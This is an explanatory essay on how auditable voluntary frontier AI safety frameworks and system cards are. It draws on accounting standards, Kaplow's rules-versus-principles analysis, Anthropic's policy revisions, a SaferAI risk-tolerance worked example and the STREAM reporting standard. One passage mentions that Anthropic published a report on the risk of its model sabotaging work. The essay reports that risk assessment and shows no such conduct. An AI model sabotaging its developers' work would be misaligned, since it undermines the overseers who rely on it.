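# Flexibility and auditability in voluntary AI safety reporting

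## What voluntary safety reports are and what makes them auditable

In voluntary AI safety reporting, companies that build advanced AI models publish how they look for severe risks in those models, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or humans losing control of an AI system, and what they do to limit those risks. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, when no law required them to. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish and comply with such a policy, but the developers still write the policies themselves.

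The wording of a voluntary safety report determines how much an outsider can check. A company that promises to test its models "as appropriate" can change its methods as the science changes, but the vague wording also makes it very hard for anyone to show that the company broke its promise.

### The documents

The central document is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, last revised December 2025) compares the published policies. Most frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must put particular safeguards in place.

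In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. The framework measures that help against the tools available in 2021 and counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The threshold is fairly definite, but "sufficiently" is much more open to interpretation.

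A system card, which some companies call a model card, covers a single model. The company publishes it with the model to report test results and describe safeguards. The card is often the main public account of how the company applied its safety framework to that model.

Other reports cover a whole organization. The HAIP reporting framework is the questionnaire of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs it, and organizations answer voluntarily and publicly. Because they all answer the same questions, a reader can in principle compare their answers directly, which is hard to do with frameworks that each company structures in its own way.

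These documents were never likely to contain everything, and even people who favour more disclosure expect the public to see only part of what is reported. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls for more reporting so that people understand the risks, developers improve their practice and governments can anticipate what is coming. Yet under its scheme, only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would go to governments, other developers and independent experts who can keep it secure.

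Some companies had safety frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul, but the practice spread afterward. On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. ("Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.) The companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR counts four later signatories, and twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025.

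The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mix firm and loose wording. Signatories will assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times. Lawyers and auditors would call this discretionary language because it leaves the company free to act or not. A note at the end is less permissive: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

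The transparency clause commits companies to being open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would add to the danger or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies are still to share the fuller detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate. Some exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of a weapons-related test could help someone who wants to cause harm. But outsiders cannot repeat a company's weighing of harm against benefit without knowing what it left out. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed to this limit and quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

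### What an audit needs

A commitment is auditable when an independent person with access to the evidence could use a stated criterion to decide whether the company met it. Accountants have long worked on each part of that definition. Their international standard for checking anything other than past financial statements is ISAE 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) gives in full.

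A criterion is a statement of what must be true for the company to have met its commitment. Under ISAE 3000, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. AI frameworks are most likely to fail on reliability, which requires that different auditors applying the same criterion in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Offering a lighter check does not solve the problem, because even a light check requires a subject that auditors can evaluate consistently. The auditor can, however, limit the work to the parts that have suitable criteria and tell readers that it covers nothing else. For a typical safety framework, the auditor would probably give a conclusion on some clauses and not on others.

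Criteria may come from a law, a recognized body of experts, or the company itself. An external standard is a published set of criteria written by someone other than the company being assessed. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they are set by law, or if a recognized body issued them after a transparent process and they are relevant to the report's readers. Auditors may not presume this of criteria written for a particular occasion, and a company's own safety framework is closer to this type.

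An auditor also needs evidence. Under ISAE 3000, auditors seek all relevant records, any further information they request, and unrestricted access to staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sorts the possible sources of evidence at an AI company into four groups. Structural sources, such as organization charts, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include internal reports, operational sources include staff interviews, and technical sources are the models, monitoring systems and code. But most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public information. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, would have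 the fullest access, close to that of the company's own staff.

Access and evidence together determine the assurance level, which is how much confidence the auditor's conclusion can carry. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's statement holds. In a limited assurance engagement, the accountant says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. This weaker conclusion may be true but offer little confidence if the accountant made only a short check with few documents.

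In the accountants' code of ethics, independence covers both the auditor's state of mind and how the relationship with the client looks from outside. Fees, financial interests and long association with a client can all threaten it. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from a British accountancy body, an engagement also involves a responsible party, a practitioner who checks, and at least one intended user other than the responsible party. That user can be the company's own board, so a review can be genuine without giving the public any information.

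People who call for an audit of an AI company may have different questions in mind. One is whether the report is accurate, including whether the model got the score that the system card gives and whether the company omitted a test that went badly. (Under ISAE 3000, an omission can be a misstatement.) A compliance review checks whether the company did what its own framework says. An adequacy review assesses whether following that framework would keep risk acceptably low.

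Any combination of answers is possible. A company might accurately report that it released a model without the tests it had promised, and another might comply fully with a framework whose thresholds are far too high. The questions also require different reviewers. Homewood and colleagues, who deal only with compliance, suggest one of the four largest accounting firms as the reviewer in their minimal version and add specialist evaluators in the more ambitious ones. Judging adequacy requires a view on questions such as how much help a novice would need to produce a pathogen. If a review covers only compliance, the company that promised least will find it easiest to pass.

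The Seoul commitments also distinguish a company's compliance with its framework from the framework's adequacy. Signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess both. A company could satisfy that clause by saying that outsiders aren't involved.

### Rules and principles

Lawyers and accountants argued over the same choice of wording long before AI companies faced it. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what counts as compliance. A principle, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves compliance to be judged after the event. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, calls a principle a "standard". "Principle" is clearer for AI frameworks, where "standard" also means a published set of criteria.

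Kaplow distinguishes rules from principles by when someone works out what they require. Drafters do this for a rule before anyone acts, so rules typically take more work to create. A principle is easier to write but tends to require more work afterwards, because each person deciding how to act must interpret it, and so must whoever judges the act later. He treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be simple and a principle can call for a complicated inquiry.

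The trade-off can be written as an inequality (the notation is not Kaplow's). Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a principle costs P to write and p each time. Over n applications, the rule costs less in total when R − P < n(p − r). If a rule costs less to apply than a principle, the case for a rule gets stronger as the same question comes up more often.

For AI frameworks, this gives reasons both for and against rules. A company releases few frontier models in a year, and a test that suits one may be useless for the next, so a rule may apply only a few times before it needs rewriting. But many readers, including customers, governments and rival companies, have to work out what an open phrase means at every release. Kaplow's second point also favours rules. When people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are more likely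 to follow it than a principle whose meaning is settled only later.

Accountants had a similar debate after the US corporate scandals of the early 2000s. Congress asked whether American accounting had become too dependent on rules, and staff at the financial markets regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), responded with a study published in July 2003 (SEC, 2003). The staff criticized both relying too heavily on detailed rules and relying only on broad principles. They found that numerical cut-offs helped companies follow the letter of a rule while evading its purpose. For example, an old standard on mergers set twelve conditions for a treatment known as pooling of interests. A company that acquired 90% of another through an exchange of stock could qualify, but one that acquired 89% could not, although the two deals were nearly the same in substance.

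The staff thought principles with little guidance were no better, because they left accountants to exercise judgement without a framework. This made companies' accounts harder to compare and later disputes more likely. The staff recommended a middle option, "objectives-oriented" standards. Each would state its purpose, give enough detail for people to apply it consistently, allow few exceptions and avoid percentage tests. IAS Plus's *FASB response on principles-based accounting* (2004) reported that the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US standards, agreed with the recommendations.

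This is expert opinion, not a measured result. The SEC staff wrote that the size of the benefits and costs was extremely difficult to assess, and that nobody could test the approach empirically before adopting it. Their opinion also depended on other reforms of the time, which required executives to certify their companies' results and created a public board to inspect auditors. The staff thought that without these reforms, objectives-oriented standards would bring smaller benefits at a higher cost.

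That condition matters a good deal for AI. People decide what a principle required only after the event, so the decision has to rest with someone others trust. In law this is a court, and in accounting it is an auditor whose work inspectors check. A purely voluntary safety framework provides for neither a court nor an auditor. If OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk and no outsider has the standing or the access to disagree, OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards were sufficient.

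### One promise in three wordings

The wording of a safety commitment matters, for example, when a company wants to promise to test its models for biological weapons risk before release.

A company could write, "We will evaluate our models for biological risk before release, as appropriate." If it then releases a model without testing it, it can say that testing was not appropriate in this case, and the auditor has no criterion for disputing that. If the company did test the model, the auditor can confirm that it did, and so check the accuracy of its report. But the auditor can almost never find that the company breached the commitment. The company also remains free to change its methods as technology changes, because it never committed to a particular one.

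The company could instead state a purpose: "Before we release a model substantially more capable than our last, we will test it thoroughly enough to judge whether it could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will record our reasons." An auditor can reach a conclusion in clear cases. Releasing a major new model without testing it is a breach, and so is failing to keep the record. In less clear cases, two competent auditors could disagree over "substantially" or "thoroughly enough", and the company risks a reviewer seeing the matter differently a year later. When technology changes, the company can adopt a better test without changing the text.

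The third wording has a fixed trigger, test and deadline: "If we train a model with at least four times the computing power of the last model we tested, we will run version 3 of our published biology test on it and give the results to our safety committee at least 14 days before release." To check this, an auditor needs the computing records, the test logs and the date on which the committee received the results. With these, auditors can tell with high confidence whether the company kept its commitment, and any two of them should agree.

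This wording becomes less useful over time, though. A model trained with 3.9 times the computing power falls outside the testing requirement, much as the 89% merger fell outside pooling. So does a model whose new abilities come from better training methods rather than more computing power. Once models score near the maximum on version 3, the company learns almost nothing from the test but must keep running it or break its promise. It can revise the framework, but outsiders may read the revision as a retreat, whatever the reason. An auditor could still issue clean compliance reports, because whether the test still detects danger is a question of adequacy.

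The middle wording can be made easier to check without rewriting it. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer could translate a framework into audit controls, which are specific, testable procedures that show the company is carrying out a commitment. For the middle wording, one control might be a signed memo, dated before release, that lists the tests and explains why the team chose them. A reviewer can check whether the memo exists and whether the tests took place. The reviewer must still judge whether the tests were thorough enough, but can now do so using the reasoning the company recorded at the time.

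There are three competing views on how to balance flexibility and auditability. Defenders of flexible frameworks think companies should keep their wording open while the science is young, because rigid promises would soon go out of date and might deter companies from promising anything. Advocates of specific commitments want named triggers, tests and deadlines, because they think the public cannot rely on a promise if nobody could show that it was broken. Supporters of independent review would let companies keep flexible wording as long as outsiders with real access test whether companies keep their promises.

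## The case for flexible frameworks

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case for publishing safety frameworks while they are still rough. He set it out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He had already helped design the first safety framework of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he later led the rewriting of it. The essay discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through his spouse, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

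### Publish early, then revise

Karnofsky starts from how little anyone knows about measuring AI risks. The US nuclear regulator can quantify a power plant's risk because it looks at a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators ask for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Worries about AI are more numerous and vaguer, and even one of them raises questions that nobody can yet answer well. To assess the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a company would want to know which steps the model makes easier, for which weapons and which kinds of people, and by how much. It would also want to know what could stop those people from getting round the safeguards or stealing the model. There are no past incidents to study because the worry is about future systems, and firm answers may come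 only after dangerous systems exist.

Karnofsky then argues that reaching some consensus on the risks, and building solid practice around it, could take decades, as it did in other industries. Some people think AI development should stop until then, and others think regulation should wait. He thinks the possibility of such a long wait makes both ideas less appealing and less realistic.

His alternative comes from the software business, where a company releases an early version of a product, finds its flaws and fixes them. He thinks companies can treat safety commitments the same way, and several already did. Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory, OpenAI labelled its own "Beta", and Anthropic described its commitments as a current best guess. These were if-then commitments, the term Karnofsky (2024) had used in another essay six days earlier for promises that tie safeguards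 to thresholds. His definition included delaying deployment if necessary, so this was still part of the flexible view in December 2024.

Much of the argument depends on what companies would do if they didn't make preliminary commitments. Karnofsky wrote that they would probably put off managing these risks until they understood them much better, rather than make rigorous commitments. If he is right, critics gain little by complaining that a framework lacks rigour. He asked them to look instead at how often companies revise their frameworks, and at whether they list the important open questions and eventually resolve them. He acknowledged that companies were doing poorly on that test at the time. Few had published revisions, and many had no framework at all.

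That claim was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. California's law prevents large developers from responding to criticism by publishing nothing, although they can still publish reports with little substance.

Karnofsky is more cautious about applying the method to government, because every change to a statute means a new political fight. He suggests, among other options, a law that requires broad features, such as third-party audits, and leaves the details to the companies. He therefore treats flexible wording as compatible with outside scrutiny.

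### Who should supply the technical detail

The policy analyst Dean Ball has a different reason for keeping technical detail out of the law. He doubts lawmakers would get it right. Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, concedes that the public relies mostly on faith in the leading companies. He still opposes government safety standards for now because he thinks officials would probably make safety practices worse. He also argues that more capable AI will change which standards are possible and desirable. He expects "technologists rather than technocrats" to lead in writing them, so he sees it as partly a strength that the California law leaves the content to developers.

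*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) had already described a case in which detailed criteria went out of date. Several laws and bills defined frontier models by a fixed characteristic, such as the computing power used in training. Companies then began to build reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from a large extra stage of training after the main one. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. He adds that companies now update their models almost weekly, so it is hard to say which "model" a rule covers. He would rather regulate the company as a whole.

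The example is a good one, but it counts against only one kind of detail, a fixed proxy for danger. It has little bearing on a promise to finish a test before release or to record the reasons for a decision. Ball also doesn't think companies should judge their own compliance. Ball argues that because companies write the content themselves, the lack of any way to verify that they follow it matters more.

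Anthropic's own experience is closer to the point. On the page where it logs changes to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) includes a review from October 2024 that admits to four shortfalls in the policy's first year:

- One round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic wrote that the extra time had improved the tests.
- Staff had replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with tasks they thought better. On one reading, they should have amended the policy first.
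- The policy called for a safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company's techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

Anthropic decided it needed more flexibility and better compliance tracking, and lengthened the testing interval to six months. The first three items support the argument that specifying details early can lock in the wrong test, because the policy required something that staff either considered worse or could not do. The last item, a three-day delay, looks like an ordinary lapse, though readers can discuss it only because the policy named a deadline.

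### Thresholds and honest reporting

Defenders of flexibility also argue that hard thresholds can make a company's reports less honest. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching each capability threshold required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic could not put them in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment. The company that tested the model and judged the results would also face these requirements if it found that the model had reached a threshold.

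In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, speaking from inside Anthropic, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

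A February 2026 decision shows where such pressure could have an effect. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It determined that the model had not, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Partly for that reason, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it had not declared the threshold crossed. People making a judgement this subjective could come to favour the convenient answer without lying.

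Still, the evidence that thresholds distorted Anthropic's reports is weak. Most of it comes from one insider who wanted the policy changed, and he describes pressure rather than a wrong result. Another remedy is to let someone who would not be harmed by a pause decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Removing the penalty for crossing a threshold reduces the temptation to deny that a model is dangerous, but it also removes much of the reason for having a threshold.

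### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. The new version omits Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Williams and Freund trace the old pledge's exceptions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pledge to be binding.

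Anthropic (2026) described the old policy's results as mixed when it announced the change. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models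 are available by the time they end.

Meanwhile, the US federal government had done little about AI safety, and Anthropic thought the next levels of safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

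The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main justification for flexible frameworks. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

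Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections stay in the first group. Security strong enough to stop states from stealing its models is now only an industry recommendation. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models.

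Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside the board, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The latest version, 3.4, is dated 8 July 2026.

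### Objections and replies

Some critics saw the rewrite as a breach of trust. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In a follow-up, he added that many people had relied on those promises when they made important decisions. The comparison with software leaves out this problem with early release, because someone who took a job or supported a law because of a promise cannot undo that choice as easily as a software user can move to the next version.

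Karnofsky's first premise, that the science is immature, also explains only some kinds of vagueness. It explains why a company might not know which biology test it will run in two years, but not why it would be vague about who approves a release or how many people work on safety. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither commitment depends on unsettled science, and both would cost fairly little.

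The software analogy also works only if revisions improve the product. Revisions can weaken a framework, and the company that writes it would benefit from weaker wording. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It described the revision as minor, and perhaps it was, but it would count as progress under Karnofsky's suggestion of counting revisions.

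Defenders can answer that Anthropic publishes each version and logs its changes, so readers can see what it has weakened. Williams and Freund also point out that version 3.0 lowered none of the safeguards already in place. They were rather negative about the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They reason that keeping the pledge would have forced Anthropic either to pause and fall behind or to invoke its exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place promises it will not keep. They worry that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies may cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without publishing anything like a Risk Report.

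The most damaging objection is that a commitment provides no assurance if it gives way under competition, which is when the public most needs assurance. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that even well-intentioned companies would do this, because training frontier models takes billions of dollars and investors will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher also points out that Anthropic's policy was never legally binding, because the company complies with California's law through a separate document.

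Anthropic replies that a unilateral commitment binds only the company that makes it. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make such commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A pause by one careful developer might therefore do little to reduce the total danger, and might increase it if less careful developers took the lead. Gallagher partly agrees, writing that the old policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone.

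This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't show that the commitment provides assurance. If a company will keep its promise only while doing so barely sets it back in the race, readers learn almost nothing from the promise about what the company will do under pressure. The argument also assumes that a lone pause would have no effect on anyone else. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted wider action, although they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They add that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it has.

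The remaining case for flexibility is more modest than the one Karnofsky made in 2024. A flexible framework can lead staff to build safeguards sooner, as Anthropic says its policy did with its filters, and can lead a company to publish its reasoning, but the public cannot tell from it whether the company will stop.

### Evidence that would count against the view

The direction and timing of revisions would be better evidence than their number. If companies mostly loosened their frameworks, and did so shortly before a requirement would have become burdensome, it would be hard to argue that early release leads to better risk management. Anthropic's record so far is mixed. It dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026, but gave its trust more power over outside review two months later.

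Karnofsky's other test was whether companies resolve their open questions. Independent oversight is a good question to track, because he noted in 2024 that early frameworks already listed it as an aspiration. In version 3.0, Anthropic required outside review only in narrow circumstances that did not apply to its models at the time, although it was running pilots. If review is still mostly optional after several more generations of models, Anthropic will have left the question open despite having the time that early release was supposed to provide.

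The argument about honest reporting is testable too. If the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement, its reports should be franker now that the threat has gone. Outside reviewers who see the same evidence could check this. If they regularly found more danger than Anthropic reported, the pledge to pause was probably not the main source of the pressure to understate risk.

The Roadmap offers a simpler way to check whether public goals work without penalties. Anthropic has said it will try not to make goals less ambitious just because it cannot meet them. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals, including one to launch a set of ambitious security research projects. Launching projects is fairly easy, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. If it missed those and swapped them for easier ones, that would suggest that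 goals like these do not push a company very hard.

A company could also disprove part of the view by keeping specific, dated commitments through several generations of models without running useless tests or repeatedly rewriting the text. That would show that detail is less of a burden than Karnofsky and Ball suppose.

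## The case for specific and measurable commitments

Advocates of specific commitments think a framework is useful to outsiders only if they can measure its terms. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable", a customer or a government official cannot tell how much risk that is, whether the safeguards keep risk to that level, or whether the company will accept more next year.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organization SaferAI, describes how a company could do better. Much of the framework is borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

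### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Under their scheme, a company first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. They prefer to state this as a probability and a severity over a period, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. If nobody can put a number on the severity, the company can describe the harm in words and quantify only the probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

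The company can't measure such a probability directly, so it picks two things it can measure. A key risk indicator, usually the model's score on a set of dangerous tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often testers get past the safeguards, is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. The company sets a threshold for each. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the company stops development until they can.

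A risk model links the two thresholds through a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen, with an estimate for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest getting these estimates from structured surveys of experts. Experts could say, for example, which hacking tasks an AI model would have to manage before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company. A test built from those tasks would show whether a model had reached the level linked to that estimated increase in risk.

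Suppose a company worries that criminals will use its model for cyberattacks. It sets its tolerance at a 1% chance per year that the model's help leads to an attack costing $500 million or more. Its staff then estimate, for a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skill, that:

- 50 criminal groups a year would try to use the model for a large attack;
- usable help from the model would raise each group's chance of breaking in by 2 percentage points;
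- one successful break-in in ten would cost at least $500 million.

Without safeguards, the model would cause 50 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.1 such attacks a year, or roughly a 10% chance per year, which is ten times the tolerance. To reduce that chance to 1%, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of the groups from getting usable help. The company can now write its commitment: "If a model scores 60% or more on our hacking test, we will not release it until testing shows that our safeguards stop at least 90% of skilled attackers."

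In general, if N groups try, the model adds u to each group's chance of success, a share c of successes is catastrophic and the tolerance is T, then the safeguards must stop at least 1 − T/(N × u × c) of the groups. Any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the safeguards' strength determine the third. If a model that scored 80% added 5 percentage points instead of 2, the safeguards would have to stop 96% of the groups. A company whose best safeguards stop only 90% could not release that model without exceeding its tolerance. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks and companies can more easily limit what their models can do.

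The arithmetic is simple, but several of the numbers are close to guesses.

| Number in the example | Value | How well anyone can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 1% per year | The company chooses it, so there is nothing to estimate |
| Groups that try each year | 50 | Badly, because nobody knows how many would turn to a model for this |
| Added chance of a break-in | 2 percentage points | Badly, because experts have to guess from test tasks |
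| Break-ins that cost $500 million or more | 1 in 10 | Roughly, because past attacks give some guide but losses this large are rare |
| Score on the hacking test | 60% | Well, if the testers draw out the model's full ability |
| Groups that the safeguards stop | 90% | Fairly well in a test, less well against real criminals |

The safeguards the company needs depend heavily on these guesses. If only 5 groups tried each year, the company would need no safeguards to stay within its tolerance. If 500 tried, it would have to stop 99% of them. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

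### What a stated tolerance adds

An auditor could check the if-then rule without knowing the tolerance, because the rule depends only on the test score and the share of attackers stopped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also written at SaferAI, gives two reasons to state the tolerance anyway. A company that doesn't state one still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily question that decision. A stated tolerance also gives outsiders a fixed point for judging whether the company has weakened its standards.

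In the cyberattack example, suppose the company relaxes its control threshold from 90% to 80%. If it never stated a tolerance, it can call this an adjustment and leave readers to guess what it means. If it has published its tolerance and estimates, anyone can work out that the risk has doubled to 2% per year. The company must then either raise its tolerance openly or defend a lower estimate, such as 25 groups a year instead of 50. Either might be reasonable, but readers would know which the company had chosen.

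Specific and measurable commitments address a weakness in the case for flexible frameworks. Defenders of flexibility expect companies to revise their frameworks often, but readers need to know whether a company made a revision because it learned something or simply because it decided to accept more risk. Readers currently have little evidence for judging this, since all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance.

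A company could still adjust its estimates until their sum fell within the tolerance, because the inputs are so uncertain. This is one reason for someone else to set the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do it in principle, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft by requiring that catastrophic failures happen less than once per billion flight hours. But aviation authorities have long accident records, and nobody has such records for catastrophes caused by AI. For now, a tolerance for AI risk would mostly be a statement of the company's intentions. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its if-then rule, but not that the rule kept the risk below 1%.

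### STREAM, a detailed standard for system cards

Even a measurable threshold helps readers only if they know how the company measured its model against it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, then proposed a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It applies only to the parts of system cards that report benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how its designers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions.

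Each criterion has a set of minimum details and a set of further details. A card gets half a point if it contains all the minimum details, a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders have enough information for independent scrutiny only when a card fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They included the half point to recognize companies that make an honest but incomplete effort.

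One criterion requires the card to state, at a minimum, whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. If the test is not central to the safety assessment, saying so is enough for full credit. Otherwise, full credit requires the score ranges that would indicate the presence or absence of the capability, a brief justification for them, and a statement of whether the company chose them before or after running the test. If the company interprets the scores differently from the test's designer, it must disclose that too. In a sample answer, an imaginary company counts any score below 60%, the level of human novices, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills.

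Another criterion requires the card to describe, at a minimum, the results or other evidence that could have significantly changed the company's conclusion about the model's risk. For example, if a model did badly on some easy tests and the company concluded that it was below a risk threshold, the card must describe what combination of results would have put it above the threshold. For full credit, the card must also state whether the company registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. The company may change its interpretation later, as long as it acknowledges the change.

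These criteria reward disclosure rather than good practice, so a company can get full credit for admitting that it chose its score ranges after seeing the results. McCaslin and colleagues intended this, and they warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

To make grading more consistent, five people scored two recent system cards with a late draft of STREAM, and its wording was then clarified. ISAE 3000 also requires auditors' criteria to give consistent results. But when Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the finished standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they could not avoid some subjective judgement.

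Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all helped write STREAM, graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the three graders worked separately, then all three settled any differences. They also invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight got full credit in at least one report for at least one test, eight got partial credit at best, and seven got no credit in any report.

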